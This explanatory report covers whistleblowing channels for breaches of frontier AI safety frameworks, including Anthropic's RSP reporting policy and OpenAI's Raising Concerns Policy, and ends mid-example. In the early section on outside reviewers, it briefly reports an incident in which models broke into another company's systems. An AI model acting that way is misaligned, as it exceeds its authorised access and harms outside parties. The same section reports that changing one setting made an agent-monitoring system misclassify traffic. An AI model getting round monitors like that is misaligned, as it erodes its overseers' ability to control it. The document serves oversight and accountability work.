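# Internal channels for reporting breaches of AI safety frameworks

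## What an internal reporting channel is and how a report moves through it

An internal reporting channel is a way for staff to report a suspected breach of the law or company policy within their company. It may be a named officer, a web form, a board member, or a hotline that an outside vendor runs. Large companies have long used such channels for fraud and harassment. Some AI developers now promise their staff a channel for reporting breaches of the company's own safety framework.

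A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The usual concerns are chemical and biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over the models. Typically the developer names a level of capability it considers dangerous, commits to testing its models for it, and lists the safeguards it will have in place if a model reaches that level. Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Most frameworks and reporting channels began as voluntary policy, but lawmakers have started to require both. Noncompliance is a failure by the developer or its staff to do what the framework says.

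### Who can see a breach

Nearly everything a developer promises in a safety framework happens inside the company. A customer can see that a released model refuses a dangerous request, but cannot know whether anyone tested the model before the company's own engineers began to use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment generates none of the user reports, press coverage or independent studies that a public release does, so governments and the public cannot reliably tell "whether stated safety protocols are followed".

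The gap also exists within the company. Homewood and colleagues list the board, senior management and employees on unrelated projects among those who cannot see whether the people implementing the framework are following it. Only a handful of people on one or two teams may therefore be able to witness a given breach, which matters a good deal for anonymity.

Outside reviewers have begun to examine AI developers more closely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how most outside evaluations have tested models through a remote interface, without access to the developer's live internal systems. In March 2026, however, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its system for monitoring internal AI agents. Among other things, METR found that changing one setting made the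 system misclassify agent traffic, so much less of it was likely to be monitored. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems. The chief executives of both developers have since committed to hosting more such assessments.

These visits suggest that outsiders may not have to rely on whistleblowing to learn whether developers apply their voluntary safety standards, although Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* called it "likely the only way" in late 2025. But the visits were short and narrow, and in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found no standardised external audits of compliance. Even onsite reviewers need someone to direct them to the relevant logs. Charnock and colleagues expect that employees may tell these reviewers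 about concerns they have not raised with management.

### An engineer's report: intake

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer maintains the tools its researchers use to work with AI agents. A new model appears in those tools, with permission to run code on the company's servers. The developer's safety framework commits it to testing every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before internal deployment. The engineer checks the evaluation log and finds a six-week-old test of an earlier version but none of this one, so she concludes that somebody skipped the test.

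*Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides the handling of a report into four steps: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. A finer division is more useful here because reports tend to get lost between steps.

Intake is when the company receives the report. The engineer could tell her manager in the corridor, and under the guideline a spoken report counts, but if the manager doesn't write it down, the company has no record of it. She may also decide not to report at all. Homewood and colleagues list four reasons staff withhold information from outside reviewers, all of which would apply equally to an internal web form: fear of retaliation, the belief that nothing will change, the wish to keep high pay, and worry about confidentiality agreements.

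If she does use the form, she has to decide whether to give her name. In an anonymous report, the recipients do not learn who made it, so she does not have to rely on anyone's discretion. But an investigator cannot ask her follow-up questions unless the channel has a two-way mailbox, and she may still be identifiable. If only five people ever open the evaluation log, for example, the report narrows the possible authors to those five. A confidential report is easier to investigate, but she has to trust the few people who know her name to keep their promise not to reveal it, and ISO allows for disclosure where the law requires it. Under the European Union's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), someone who reports anonymously, is later identified and then suffers retaliation can still qualify for protection.

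Good faith requires the person reporting to reasonably believe that the concern could be true, but she does not have to be right. A missing entry in the log is a fair basis for that belief, even if a colleague turns out to have run the test and filed the result elsewhere.

### Triage, and the line between a breach and a disagreement

The recipient must then triage the report, deciding what kind of complaint it is, how urgent it is and whether anything has to happen immediately. The engineer's report probably does need immediate action, because the model is running while the report sits in a queue. The company might reduce the model's permissions for a few days, and it should certainly preserve the logs. A recipient from human resources could easily miss the urgency, since a missing line in an evaluation log looks like late paperwork.

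Whoever triages a report also has to distinguish noncompliance from disagreement. If the company committed to running a test before deployment and nobody ran it, that is noncompliance, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Now suppose the evaluators ran the test, the model scored just below the danger level, and the responsible executive approved the launch. An engineer who thinks the danger level is set too high is disagreeing with a decision the framework allows. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction for outside reviews, separating compliance reviews, which examine whether a company does what its framework says, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its implementation are good enough.

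The disagreement may well matter more for safety than the breach, since a company can comply perfectly with a poor framework. It needs different handling because an investigator can use logs to establish whether a test took place, but not where the danger level ought to be. The American foreign service has kept the two apart for decades. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) reserves a "Dissent Channel" for dissenting views on substantive foreign policy and excludes complaints about management. If a company has only one channel and no such rule, the recipient of a report can relabel an awkward breach as a difference of opinion and close the case. The opposite error also happens, when someone who lost an argument about a launch reports it as a violation.

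Vague wording also makes breaches harder to identify. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 framework in which Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Anthropic could not breach this statement, because "may" leaves it free not to seek that input. They suggest, among other remedies, turning each commitment into controls that a reviewer can answer with yes or no. For the imaginary developer, a reviewer might check whether the launch ticket links to a test of that exact version. Without a control like this, whether her report describes a breach depends on what counts as a new model. Kwon and Casper point out that developers can fine-tune internal systems continuously, with no release dates to separate one version from the next.

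### Conflict check and assignment

Before anyone investigates a report, someone should check whether the people who will handle it have a stake in the outcome. The head of research wanted the model in use, the safety officer should have noticed the missing test, and the legal department would have to defend the company if the matter came out. Transformer raised this last conflict about OpenAI, whose channels run through its legal team. The check comes too late if the web form has already sent a copy to the executive whose decision is in question, so a channel needs a second recipient, outside that executive's control, from the start.

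The report then needs an investigator who is both independent and competent, and it can be hard to find both in one person. The people who best understand the missing test are the ones who were supposed to run it, while an outside auditor may not know what a proper test looks like. Homewood and colleagues met the same problem when they compared possible outside reviewers. They rated large accounting firms high on compliance work and low on AI expertise, gave firms that evaluate AI models the opposite ratings, and suggested pairing the two. A developer could do something similar with its own staff by pairing an internal auditor with an evaluator from an unrelated team. It also matters who chooses the investigator, and the US Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask about this when they judge a company's compliance program, in the guidance reproduced in Foley & Lardner's *Redline Evaluation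 of Corporate Compliance Programs March 2023 v. Sept. 2024* (2024).

### Fact-finding and the finding

To establish whether the test happened, the investigator needs the launch ticket, approval emails, evaluation results and system logs, as well as interviews with the people who made the decision. Organisation charts and board minutes show only who was responsible for the test. In a weak investigation, the investigator accepts the head of research's assurance that everything was in order without checking it. Thorough questioning can still expose the engineer, because people asked about a specific log entry can guess who noticed it.

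Retaliation may start at this stage, well before any finding. The term covers adverse treatment of someone for raising a concern or helping an investigation, so colleagues who answer investigators' questions also need protection. Retaliation is often less visible than dismissal. ISO lists changed duties, poor performance ratings and isolation among its forms, and also counts a failure to take reasonable care to prevent harm. Genuine management of a reporter's performance does not count, so a bad review three months after a report is hard to classify.

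Suppose the investigator learns that the head of research relied on the six-week-old result. The framework permits this if the new version is not materially more capable and someone records the comparison in writing, but nobody recorded it. The engineer's report is therefore partly substantiated. The company did not follow its procedure, though she was wrong that it could never launch without a fresh test. If the investigator had asked only whether a test existed, they would have found one and closed the file. Where the evidence is missing or the commitment is too vague to judge, the investigator should find the report inconclusive, and the company should record that separately from a finding that the allegation was false.

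### Correction, feedback and notice to the board

Running the overdue test fixes only this launch. A corrective action, in ISO's sense, removes the cause of a failure so that it does not recur. For example, the developer might change its launch tool so that no model goes live without a linked test or a signed comparison. The developer also has to decide whether researchers may keep using the model in the meantime. Homewood and colleagues set out a range of responses to noncompliance, from delaying nothing to delaying certain actions until the company complies in every area. A company that has not chosen a response beforehand will have to choose under pressure from a project already under way. It could also rewrite the framework to match what its staff did, which would end the noncompliance without reducing the risk.

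Feedback means telling the engineer what the company has done or plans to do, and why. The European Union's directive gives a company seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three months after that to give feedback. Three months is a long time for a model in daily use, and the company may have replaced it by then. If the engineer hears nothing, she cannot tell whether the company is investigating carefully or has discarded her report, and her colleagues will take that into account when deciding whether to report their own concerns.

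The last stage is notice to the board, whose members oversee management but depend on it for most of what they know. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function (2023)* suggests that internal audit, a unit that gives the board independent information, could serve as a contact for whistleblowers and take a case directly to the directors, though it acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit. Without this contact, the directors may get only a quarterly count of closed cases, or a summary from the executive named in the report. In a serious case, they need to be told at triage, while they can still stop the deployment. The Justice Department's guidance, in Foley & Lardner's copy, includes a test of the whole process, which is whether the company ever tracks a report from start to finish to see if its hotline works.

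### Routes that lead out of the company

If the engineer gets no answer or does not trust the channel, she can report to an authority, meaning a public body with power to act, which the European Union calls external reporting. She can also leak, passing internal information to a journalist or another outsider without permission. Or she can resign publicly and give her reasons, which may express general alarm about the company's direction without identifying a breach. Only an internal report puts the matter before people who can withdraw the model the same afternoon, but it also leaves them free to do nothing without anyone outside finding out. Transformer notes that executives fear staff will release trade secrets under the name of whistleblowing, which gives them their own reason to prefer internal reports.

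### Four questions to ask of any channel

Anyone who wants to judge a particular channel needs answers to four questions.

1. **What may be reported?** ISO counts a breach of an organisation's own policies as wrongdoing. A channel limited to violations of law could turn the engineer away.
2. **Who receives it?** The answer includes who takes over when the usual recipient is the subject of the report.
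3. **What protects the reporter?** Anonymity, confidentiality and a ban on retaliation are separate protections, and a company can offer one without the others.
4. **What evidence of use exists?** Useful evidence would include the number of reports, the share that investigators substantiated, the time they took and what the company changed afterwards.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer from published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, a scheme for rating frameworks, credits a company with a strong "speak-up culture" if its framework contains clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to maintain such a culture. A developer could therefore meet the criterion without ever having received a report.

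## Anthropic's process for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. The first version, from September 2023, included a sentence about reporting breaches. Anthropic has since rewritten that sentence twice, and in December 2025 it published the internal policy that puts it into practice. The procedure in that policy doesn't quite match what the company promises in the RSP.

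### How the clause changed

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) promised to introduce a reporting policy later, "as part of reaching ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3), the next tier of safeguards it expected its models to need. The reporting policy would allow anonymous feedback and have "an appropriate reporting chain", but Anthropic did not say who would be in that chain. Version 1.0 also created the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the RSP. Each quarter the RSO had to report any deficiencies in implementation to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

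Anthropic opened its anonymous reporting line before any of its models reached ASL-3. Employees were already discussing the working line publicly in 2024, when all the company's models were still at ASL-2. Version 2.0 expanded the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in October of that year, and the changelog lists no later change to the reporting clause until 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff could anonymously notify one person, the RSO. A separate mechanism would escalate reports about the RSO's own conduct to one or more directors. The RSO also kept the board informed about "substantial cases of noncompliance and overall trends", so the officer responsible for preventing breaches also decided which of them were substantial.

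Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, gave staff a choice of recipients for their reports. The options must include the RSO and "at least one executive who does not report to the RSO". If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, uses the same wording.

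| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | Not specified | The RSO | A choice that includes the RSO and an executive who does not report to the RSO |
| If the RSO's conduct is at issue | Not specified | Escalation to one or more directors | At least one recipient is a director |
| What the board hears | Quarterly report from the RSO on implementation and its deficiencies | Regular updates on substantial cases and trends; prompt notice of breaches that pose material risk | Quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not; prompt notice of substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk |
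| What the public hears | Not specified | Periodic information on internal reports | Notice of serious substantiated cases, if Anthropic chooses |

The quarterly updates are probably the most useful change, because they cover reports that the investigator rejected. If a director saw that the same executive had closed all eight of a year's reports as unfounded, the director would have a reason to ask for the files. A summary of "substantial cases" would not have provided that reason.

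Anthropic has to alert the board promptly only once it has found a report to be both substantiated and a material safety risk. Before then, the directors may not hear about the report until the next quarterly update. Anthropic promises to investigate "promptly" but sets no deadline.

The rewrite also dropped some older promises. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to investigating any potential breach, "reported or otherwise identified". The newer clause requires an investigation only when Anthropic receives a report. Version 2.2 also promised separate pathways for staff to raise any issue about the policy, including the overall level of risk from the company's models. The nearest equivalent in version 3.4 is internal feedback on Risk Reports, the assessments of its models' dangers that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. That feedback reaches the board and the Trust, but only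 after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report. The Trust now receives regular briefings on matters related to Risk Reports, but Anthropic promises the quarterly updates on noncompliance only to the board.

### What staff can still report as a breach

As Anthropic improved the channel, it also reduced what the RSP strictly requires. Version 1.0 committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever its safeguards lagged behind its ability to build them. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". Missing one of those goals is not a reportable breach unless Anthropic then conceals the failure.

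Anthropic must likewise either keep its safeguards in line with their description in a Risk Report or track and report any noteworthy departures. If a team switches off a monitoring system for two weeks, the company can still comply by disclosing this in the next Risk Report. That report might be months away, so an engineer who notices the shutdown on the second day can't yet know whether it is a breach.

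The policy still contains many duties that staff can check. For example, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's justification for going ahead gives a major role to the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. In an online dispute about the rewrite, one of its defenders argued that changing the RSP is completely different from violating it, and gave skipping this approval as an example of a real violation. The same person's other examples included knowingly misleading readers of a Risk Report, hiding too much from outside reviewers and retaliating against someone who reported noncompliance. These are serious breaches, but most of them would take place among executives and the few people who prepare documents for them, so few employees could see one.

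The RSO also has authority over "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so in a borderline case the RSO can decide whether a breach occurred. An employee can send the report to a different executive, but if the outcome depends on what a phrase in the RSP means, the question may well go to the RSO anyway.

### From an informal question to the board

Staff would consult Anthropic's RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reviewed the December 2025 version and stressed that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy. It covered only suspected breaches of the RSP, and Anthropic handled other misconduct, including violations of law, under unpublished policies. The channel seemed to be open to research partners and outside evaluators as well as employees. Reports went to Jared Kaplan, then the Responsible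 Scaling Officer, and reports about him went to Anthropic's president.

Anthropic revised the policy within a few months. It released the new version internally in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March. According to Anthropic, the revision adds reporting channels, lets employees ask informally about possible violations, and aligns the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP.

An employee can therefore begin by talking to someone, which is sensible when the missing test might just be in another folder. But under the revised policy, an informal conversation doesn't count as a report, so it doesn't trigger the RSP's duties to investigate, document the findings and inform the board. If a colleague wrongly assures the employee that nothing is wrong, the board may never learn that anyone asked. Anthropic could close this gap by keeping a simple record of informal questions and their answers.

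The formal routes include email and an outside hotline. Anthropic guarantees anonymity only inside the hotline tool, so an employee who emails first and asks for anonymity afterwards may have already given it up. An employee could also choose the wrong channel, since Anthropic describes three internal channels for safety concerns on its page of voluntary commitments, and the anonymous line for RSP violations is just one of them. The RSP doesn't specify what happens to a report sent through the wrong one.

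Anthropic asks people who report breaches to leave out sensitive technical details, probably because the hotline runs on another company's servers and a report about an unreleased model could contain valuable secrets. But those details may be the evidence an investigator needs. For example, a claim that a model went into internal use without the required evaluation is hard to investigate without the model's name, the date and the test. An identified reporter can supply these later on a secure internal system, but an anonymous reporter has no obvious way to do so without logging in under their own name.

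The report then reaches a case manager, with the RSO and the board further along the chain. The RSO approves decisions to develop and deploy models and, together with the chief executive, gives final approval to each Risk Report. Many serious breaches would therefore involve something the RSO had approved. If an evaluation team skipped a test and the RSO approved the launch without noticing, it is unclear whether a report about the test would concern "the conduct of the RSO". The engineer who files it may not know that the RSO approved anything, and so would have no reason to send it elsewhere.

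The two documents also differ on who receives a report that is clearly about the RSO. In the RSP, Anthropic promises that at least one recipient will be a board member. Under the published reporting policy, the report goes to "another senior leader". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has also sat on its board, so sending these reports to her would have satisfied both documents. But an employee who follows the published policy could instead send the report to a senior leader who is not on the board.

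Neither wording guarantees a recipient who is independent of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is Daniela Amodei's brother. In 2024, the alternative to the RSO was the board, and Daniela Amodei was its contact. When an employee explained this in an online discussion, another participant asked for a director who was neither of the Amodeis. The employee thought that taking a complaint about Dario to Daniela would be fine, but accepted that it might feel uncomfortable and offered to suggest adding another director. The executive whom Anthropic added in version 3.0 must not report to the RSO, but may report to the chief executive. Every developer has to choose between executives, directors and outsiders as recipients.

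Anthropic promises to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when an investigation substantiates a report. If the case also involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board and "may provide public notice", so this clause does not require it to disclose the breach publicly. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

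### How the hotline hides its users

In December 2025 Anthropic's hotline ran on software from NAVEX, a company that sells compliance tools. Using an outside vendor lets the employer receive the text of a report without technical data that could identify the sender. Neuroscale, a small company that has published its own hotline terms, makes the usual promise that it will not receive a reporter's name, email address, IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) or device identifiers from the hotline. It also warns that the recipient can read whatever the reporter writes, so an employee who describes her role in detail identifies herself.

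The employee who explained Anthropic's channel in 2024 tried the process, first searching the company's internal short links for the right page. The page had a two-page policy and a link to the vendor's site, where a reporter could write a description, upload documents and receive a random password. The reporter could use the password to log in again, add information and answer the investigator's questions. The employee stopped at the empty text box to avoid filing a nuisance report.

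A two-way mailbox of this kind only works if the reporter checks back. The vendor of an anonymous system has no address for alerting her, so a question may go unanswered for weeks if she doesn't check. If she loses the password, she normally has to start a new report and explain that it continues the old one.

The vendor also can't control what the employer records on its own equipment. A company laptop and the office network may both log a visit to the reporting site. The link to Anthropic's hotline worked from outside the company, so staff could avoid these logs by using a personal phone or computer on another network, and could still use the link after leaving their jobs. Uploaded files could still help identify the reporter, because a document may contain its author's name and editing history, and the server it came from may have recorded everyone who opened it.

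In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic plans to gather central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders", among other problems. These logs would be excellent evidence in an investigation of a skipped test, and might reveal it without anyone reporting it. But they could also show which employee looked up the test results an hour before a report came in. To protect anonymous reporters, Anthropic would have to forbid people from using the logs to identify them and restrict who can search the logs.

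### When only four people knew

Even a perfect hotline can't hide a reporter whose knowledge identifies her. Suppose a manager switches off a monitoring system that Anthropic described in its last Risk Report, and doesn't record the change. Only the manager and three engineers know, and one of the engineers reports it through the hotline. Anyone who reads the report and knows who was involved has a one in four chance of guessing the reporter at random. Encryption doesn't change those odds, because the guess relies on the report's content. The manager knows the report came from someone else, so he or she has only three names to choose from.

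Those odds assume that nothing distinguishes the candidates, which is rarely true. The manager can account for other clues by giving each candidate a weight for how likely they were to report. The probability that a candidate wrote the report is their weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If one engineer had objected to the switch-off in a meeting, the manager might think her three times as likely to report as either of the others. Her probability is then 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 60 per cent. If one of her colleagues was on leave that fortnight and didn't know about the switch-off until later, the manager might rule him out, which raises her probability to 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. The leading suspect's probability can't fall below an equal share, because the probabilities must add up to one.

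She could make herself harder to identify by writing less. If she reports only that monitoring lapsed somewhere, and twenty people knew of some lapse, a random guess at who reported it has a one in twenty chance of being right. But the investigator then has far more to search, and may find a different lapse or none. Anthropic's request to omit technical details could therefore protect a reporter slightly, while making the investigation slower and less certain.

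Routine checks would protect her more. If investigators often ask for monitoring logs anyway, a request for this one doesn't prove that anybody complained. If half of all such requests came from routine checks, the probability the manager should assign to each engineer having complained would fall from one in three to one in six, leaving aside any other clues. This only protects her from people outside the investigation, since whoever receives the report knows that it exists. Anthropic has promised regular internal reviews of how it implements the RSP, which could provide this cover if they examine individual logs.

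The employee who explained the hotline acknowledged that where only one person could have written a report, the company could do little beyond its strong commitment not to retaliate. A reporter in a small group therefore depends heavily on that commitment and on whoever enforces it inside the company. Under the published policy, complaints about retaliation go to a manager or to a People Partner, a member of the human resources staff. In the example, the manager switched off the monitoring. The engineer could go to the People Partner instead, but to argue that a poor performance review was punishment for her report, she would have to reveal that she made it. The hotline would suit such a complaint better, because the vendor already holds her original report and she could keep her name out of the first exchange.

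### Signs that anyone uses it

Public accounts from staff suggest that they know about the channel but rarely expect to need it. The employee who tried the hotline said that they would have raised a real concern in whichever internal chat channel seemed suitable. Colleagues occasionally did this when they "just wanted to check" something, and the employee was confident that more serious reports would be welcome too. In a separate discussion, another employee argued that publishing the policy mattered much less than whether Anthropic upheld it and treated it as a live option, and said that Anthropic did both. Both employees commented voluntarily in a public dispute about Anthropic, and people who distrusted the channel would have had good reason to stay out of it. Their accounts are reasonable evidence that the hotline existed and that some staff felt comfortable raising problems openly, but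 neither described an actual report or its outcome.

Figures on internal reports would be better evidence, but Anthropic no longer has a standing duty to publish any. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to periodically release information on internal reports of possible breaches, but version 3.4 has no such promise. The required contents of a Risk Report don't include reports from staff either. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new system, has a heading for looking back on development and deployment decisions but none for noncompliance reports. Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. A reviewer could usefully compare the hotline's records with the updates the board received.

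Even a published count of reports would need careful interpretation. If staff settle most concerns in chat or through informal inquiries, a year with no formal reports could mean that Anthropic kept to its policy, that colleagues fixed problems quickly, or that people were afraid to put their concerns in writing.

The breaches that Anthropic has disclosed give a little more to go on. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four cases in which it had fallen short of the letter of the first RSP:

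- It completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing model autonomy without updating the RSP, which on one reading the policy required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it hadn't designed the evaluations to provide the safety margin that the RSP specified.

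Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk and attributed their discovery to its own review of the policy's first year, not to the anonymous reporting line, which was already open. This doesn't show that the line had failed, since an engineer who knows that an evaluation is three days late because her colleagues are improving it has little reason to report it anonymously. Staff had more reason to report the third case, because weak testing can make a model look less capable than it is, and the people running the tests could have noticed. Someone may have raised it in a chat channel, but the published account wouldn't show that.

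In one of the four cases, the missing techniques, Anthropic responded by starting to track the gaps systematically. In the other three it changed the RSP, by extending the interval between evaluations to six months, clarifying the ambiguous passage and acknowledging that it couldn't yet measure the safety margin with confidence. Each change had a reasonable explanation. Rushed evaluations, for example, can be worse than late ones. Still, a member of staff who had reported the late evaluations would have seen the company relax the deadline. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility in the policy and a better way to track compliance.

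Staff can only report breaches they notice, and noticing them has become harder in one respect. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held a regular security clearance. Since July 2026, it has only had to share them with at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information was sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grew. Staff still see more than they did under version 2.2, when most saw only summaries of the equivalent reports. But because the minimum is fixed at 200, it will cover a smaller share of employees as the company grows.

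Anthropic relies on these readers to check what it leaves out of the public version of a Risk Report. It has to seek outside review if the report covers its most capable class of models and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The RSP notes that employees who have read the full text can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. To recognise a breach in the safeguards themselves, an employee needs to know both what Anthropic wrote and what its systems do. For example, an engineer who maintains a monitoring tool may know that it misses a tenth of the traffic. If the sentence claiming full coverage is redacted in her copy, she cannot know that Anthropic has made a false claim, and the 200 people who can read the sentence may never have worked on the tool.

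## OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI has a single policy for all internal reports, the Raising Concerns Policy, which covers everything from fraud and harassment to unsafe models. Since January 2026, it has explicitly invited staff to report noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. But OpenAI puts these reports through a review that it says is not a formal investigation, unless a report suggests that someone broke the framework on purpose or broke the law.

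### How the policy became public

OpenAI (2026) says its Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports at any hour, dates to April 2024. A month later, the public learned that the company had required departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, as The Information later recounted. Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, so anyone who refused to sign risked losing pay for work already done.

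Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that OpenAI said it would remove some of the harsher terms after Vox reported on them. According to AIWI, the company dropped the clauses from future contracts and released former employees from the existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. About half of them withheld their names. Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, summarised the four commitments they wanted from AI companies:

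1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that stop former employees from criticising them.
2. They would create a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board and regulators.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, so long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against someone who went public after the official channels had failed.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that a spokesperson replied by pointing to the anonymous hotline and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board. The hotline met only part of the signatories' second request, which was for a process that reached the board and regulators and whose anonymity staff could verify. Reports to the Integrity Line go to the company's own compliance staff. OpenAI now assures employees that it cannot use the line's metadata to identify them, but they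 cannot verify this.

OpenAI has not accepted the fourth request. It lets staff go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first, but it still forbids them to reveal trade secrets except in disclosures that the law protects. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked in a survey whether the policy protected disclosures to regulators, accredited journalists or civil society groups when internal channels failed. OpenAI chose the most generous answer available, but its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies, so employees would be unwise to treat that answer as permission to talk to journalists.

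On 1 July 2024, a letter to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, urged the agency to act on a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's non-disclosure agreements illegally restricted staff from speaking out about AI risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They also alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation. Restrictions on external reporting affect internal reporting too, because a manager has less reason to take a concern seriously if the person raising it has no safe way to take it elsewhere.

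OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators, Transformer reported. It also cited its whistleblower policy, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands*, but did not publish the policy until October. Nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

### From three pages to thirteen

OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to publish a policy on raising concerns, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In the three-page version, OpenAI (2024) invited staff to report violations, intentional or not, of company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. It undertook to investigate reports of misconduct, but referred concerns about business or policy decisions to the teams responsible for them.

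OpenAI's distinction between misconduct and business decisions was hard to apply to a safety framework. OpenAI said its misconduct investigations covered violations of law, regulation or the Employee Handbook, and it classed product launches as business decisions. An engineer who reported that a launch had gone ahead without a required test could not have known whether her report would be treated as a misconduct report or as a concern about a business decision. OpenAI also set no deadlines for handling reports, and it offered feedback case by case to people who gave their names.

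The 12 January 2026 revision is 13 pages long and includes deadlines for some reports and an appendix of country-specific rules. It was still the current version in early October 2026, when the Diario TI news report *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026) cited it.

In 2024, OpenAI prohibited its staff from trying to identify anyone who made an anonymous report through the Integrity Line, but the newer policy has no such ban. OpenAI does promise to respect requests for anonymity. In the European Union, it also promises not to disclose information that could reveal a reporter's identity unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. But a manager outside the EU who wants to know who reported a missing test could ask around, and might need to ask only a few people. The old ban would have been hard to enforce, but it gave the company a clear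 reason to discipline a manager who tried to identify a reporter.

### Two kinds of report

In the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) defines misconduct as conduct that violates the law or company policy, or that endangers health and safety at work. Its examples of misconduct include violations of the company's AI safety policies, but only "intentional" ones. The policy defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples of these concerns include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, biased outputs, gaps in testing and weak safeguards against known risks.

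OpenAI staff can report misconduct to their manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, a security investigations team or the Integrity Line. OpenAI prefers that they first raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion, but they can escalate a concern to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance manages the Integrity Line, so a report filed under the wrong category should still reach people who can redirect it. How a report is handled depends on the category staff choose.

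| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Did someone violate the law or a policy? | Are the right people deciding, or did they decide, with enough information? |
| Who handles it | An investigator, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| Conflict check | Before assignment | None specified |
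| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for two business days | No deadline |
| Progress | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline |
| Possible result | A finding, discipline, changes to policy or process | Closure as a decision made with appropriate involvement, or escalation |
| Route to the board | Possible notice to the Audit Committee | Possible escalation to the SSC |

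OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest when it assigns a misconduct case. Investigators then report their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI mentions no conflict check on this manager, which is a weakness because the manager might run the team that missed the test.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its whistleblowing function could independently open investigations, even into senior management, and hire outside experts without approval. This independence is valuable, but it does little to help an employee whose report is never investigated.

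### One skipped test on both tracks

Suppose OpenAI has committed, under the Preparedness Framework, to test before each major launch the filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. It releases a model with a new version of the filter, and an engineer who maintains the filter can't find any test of that version. She reports this through the Integrity Line on Monday 2 March 2026.

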